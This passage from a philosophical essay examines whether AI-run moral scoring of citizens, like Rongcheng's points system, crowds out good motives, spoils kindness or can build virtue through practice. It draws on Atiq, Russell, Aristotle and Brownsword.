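The claim about what incentives do to people is weaker. Atiq treats the claim that incentives often crowd out good motives as well established, relying partly on the day-care fine in Haifa, which has other explanations. Atiq also cites a Swiss survey in which half of the respondents accepted a nuclear waste site in their area when offered no compensation, but only a quarter did when offered between $2,175 and $6,525 a year. Only 6 percent connected the size of the payment with the level of risk, which makes fear a less likely explanation for the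 drop. Still, the survey recorded only what people said they would accept, and it concerned large payments for tolerating a single facility, not points for everyday conduct.

Atiq's argument also concerns what is good for the helper. A patient who needs blood could reasonably reply that survival matters more than the donor's self-improvement. Atiq might agree, and accepts that incentives may do enough good to justify the damage.

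Some motives may be worth crowding out. Atiq suggests that rich people who support the poor out of pity may look down on them. If a tax leads them to see the money as something they owe to fellow citizens, their motives have improved. A score could also improve the motives of a villager who treats ordinary fairness as a personal favour, but only if he came to see fairness as something he owes his neighbours. His motives would get worse if he came to see it as a way to earn points.

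### Kindness and the person who receives it

Motives also matter to the people affected by the conduct. Atiq gives the example of a friend who once cared about you but now sees you mainly to get ahead socially. The friend might do the same things as before, but Atiq thinks the friendship would be over, because friendship consists partly of the friends' reasons for spending time together.

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) warns that if moral conduct were scored, acts of kindness would become acts of "personal score maximization". If a widow's neighbour brings her soup and earns two points for it, she may wonder whether he came for her or for the points.

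A similar concern arises in contract law, where courts generally do not enforce a promise to give a present unless the recipient has relied on it. The legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, whom Atiq quotes, argues that if courts enforced such promises, neither side could be sure whether the giver acted from affection or to avoid a lawsuit. One answer is that the original promise could still have come from affection, and that making it legally binding might show even more affection. This answer does not work for a score, since the neighbour knew about the points before he made the soup.

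Even so, Russell's warning is too sweeping. The neighbour might have come anyway, in which case he is as kind as before. Recipients are also unlikely to dismiss every scored kindness. In Kraft-Todd's experiments, people gave public generosity most, but not all, of the credit they gave private generosity. And many recipients never meet the person who helped them. A patient receiving blood, for example, has little reason to care whether the donor wanted points.

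The argument is therefore strongest for personal kindness, where much of the value to the recipient is in knowing that someone cares. The harm can occur without crowding out, because the widow may doubt her neighbour's motives even if they have not changed. An operator could avoid much of this harm by leaving favours between friends and neighbours out of the score.

### Practising virtue for points

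Aristotle gives defenders of scoring their best argument. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he held that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become musicians by playing, and that good laws help by forming citizens' habits. Children often share their toys at first because a parent insists, and later because they care about the other child. Perhaps adults could likewise start being considerate to earn points and continue because they care about others.

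A case for students from the National High School Ethics Bowl, a debating competition, quotes a Chinese resident who describes something like this. The resident said drivers had begun to stop at pedestrian crossings because they feared losing points, but "now we got used to it". This is testimony about a real score, but it comes from one person, and drivers could still lose points. Getting used to stopping is also different from caring about pedestrians.

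Aristotle thought virtue required more than repeating good acts. A virtuous person must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. People can also learn bad habits through practice, as musicians do by playing badly. Similarly, residents who keep looking for the easiest way to earn points may become very good at finding it. Atiq cites Aristotle to argue, against the defenders of scoring, that incentives weaken virtue because they take away chances to act from better motives.

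Practice under a score would build character only if residents paid attention to the people they help, not just to the points. A volunteer who meets the families at a food bank may come to care about them, whatever first brought her there. Someone who uploads a photograph as proof of a donation has less chance to. Residents would also need to understand why an act is good. A parent can explain to a child that another child feels left out, but residents who lose five points don't learn the reason from the score.

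Atiq's comparison of rules and standards suggests that standards could make people think more. Under a rule, drivers must not exceed 60 miles an hour, while under a standard they must not drive unreasonably fast, so they have to consider what is reasonable. A detailed scoring rulebook like Rongcheng's leaves residents little to consider. A language model could apply a broad standard such as "be considerate", but residents might then try to work out what the model scores highly instead of what their neighbours need.

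The training would also have to end. Parents stop rewarding children for sharing and then see whether the lesson has worked. Under a permanent score, residents never find out whether they would behave well without it. The hospital evidence is discouraging, since a year or more of monitoring did not leave staff with a lasting habit of washing their hands.

### Room for moral choice

Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, asks whether technology could control people so well that they no longer make moral choices. He imagines one society that designs its technology so that nobody can do wrong, and another where people can break the rules and face punishment. An AI-run moral score is closer to the second, because a driver can still run a red light and lose points for it.

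But Brownsword also worries about technology that only detects offences, if it detects nearly all of them. Suppose running a red light saves a driver time worth one yuan, and the penalty is 50 yuan. If the police catch one offender in 100, the expected penalty is half a yuan. A driver who cares only about time and money will run the light, so those who stop must have some other reason, such as the safety of pedestrians. If cameras catch everyone, all the drivers stop, and none of them needs to think about pedestrians.

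Brownsword recognises that many people already obey the law out of fear, so better detection may only extend what existing penalties do. He also rejects the idea that choosing to do wrong is better than being conditioned to do right, because victims need to be alive before they can lead moral lives. People who are certain to be caught can still act from moral motives. On Fearnley's account, a driver who knows about the camera still deserves credit for stopping if concern for pedestrians would have been enough in normal circumstances without it, though the driver loses the chance to find out whether it would have been. Neighbours in small villages have always noticed a great deal, and *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* cautions against exaggerating how new such technological control is.

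Brownsword does not settle on an answer, but he considers one compromise in which technology prevents only the most serious threats to people's basic interests. It would be reasonable to limit moral scores in the same way. Strict monitoring is easier to defend for dangerous driving, where a wrong choice can kill someone, than for everyday favours, where it does little harm and much of the act's value comes from the motive.
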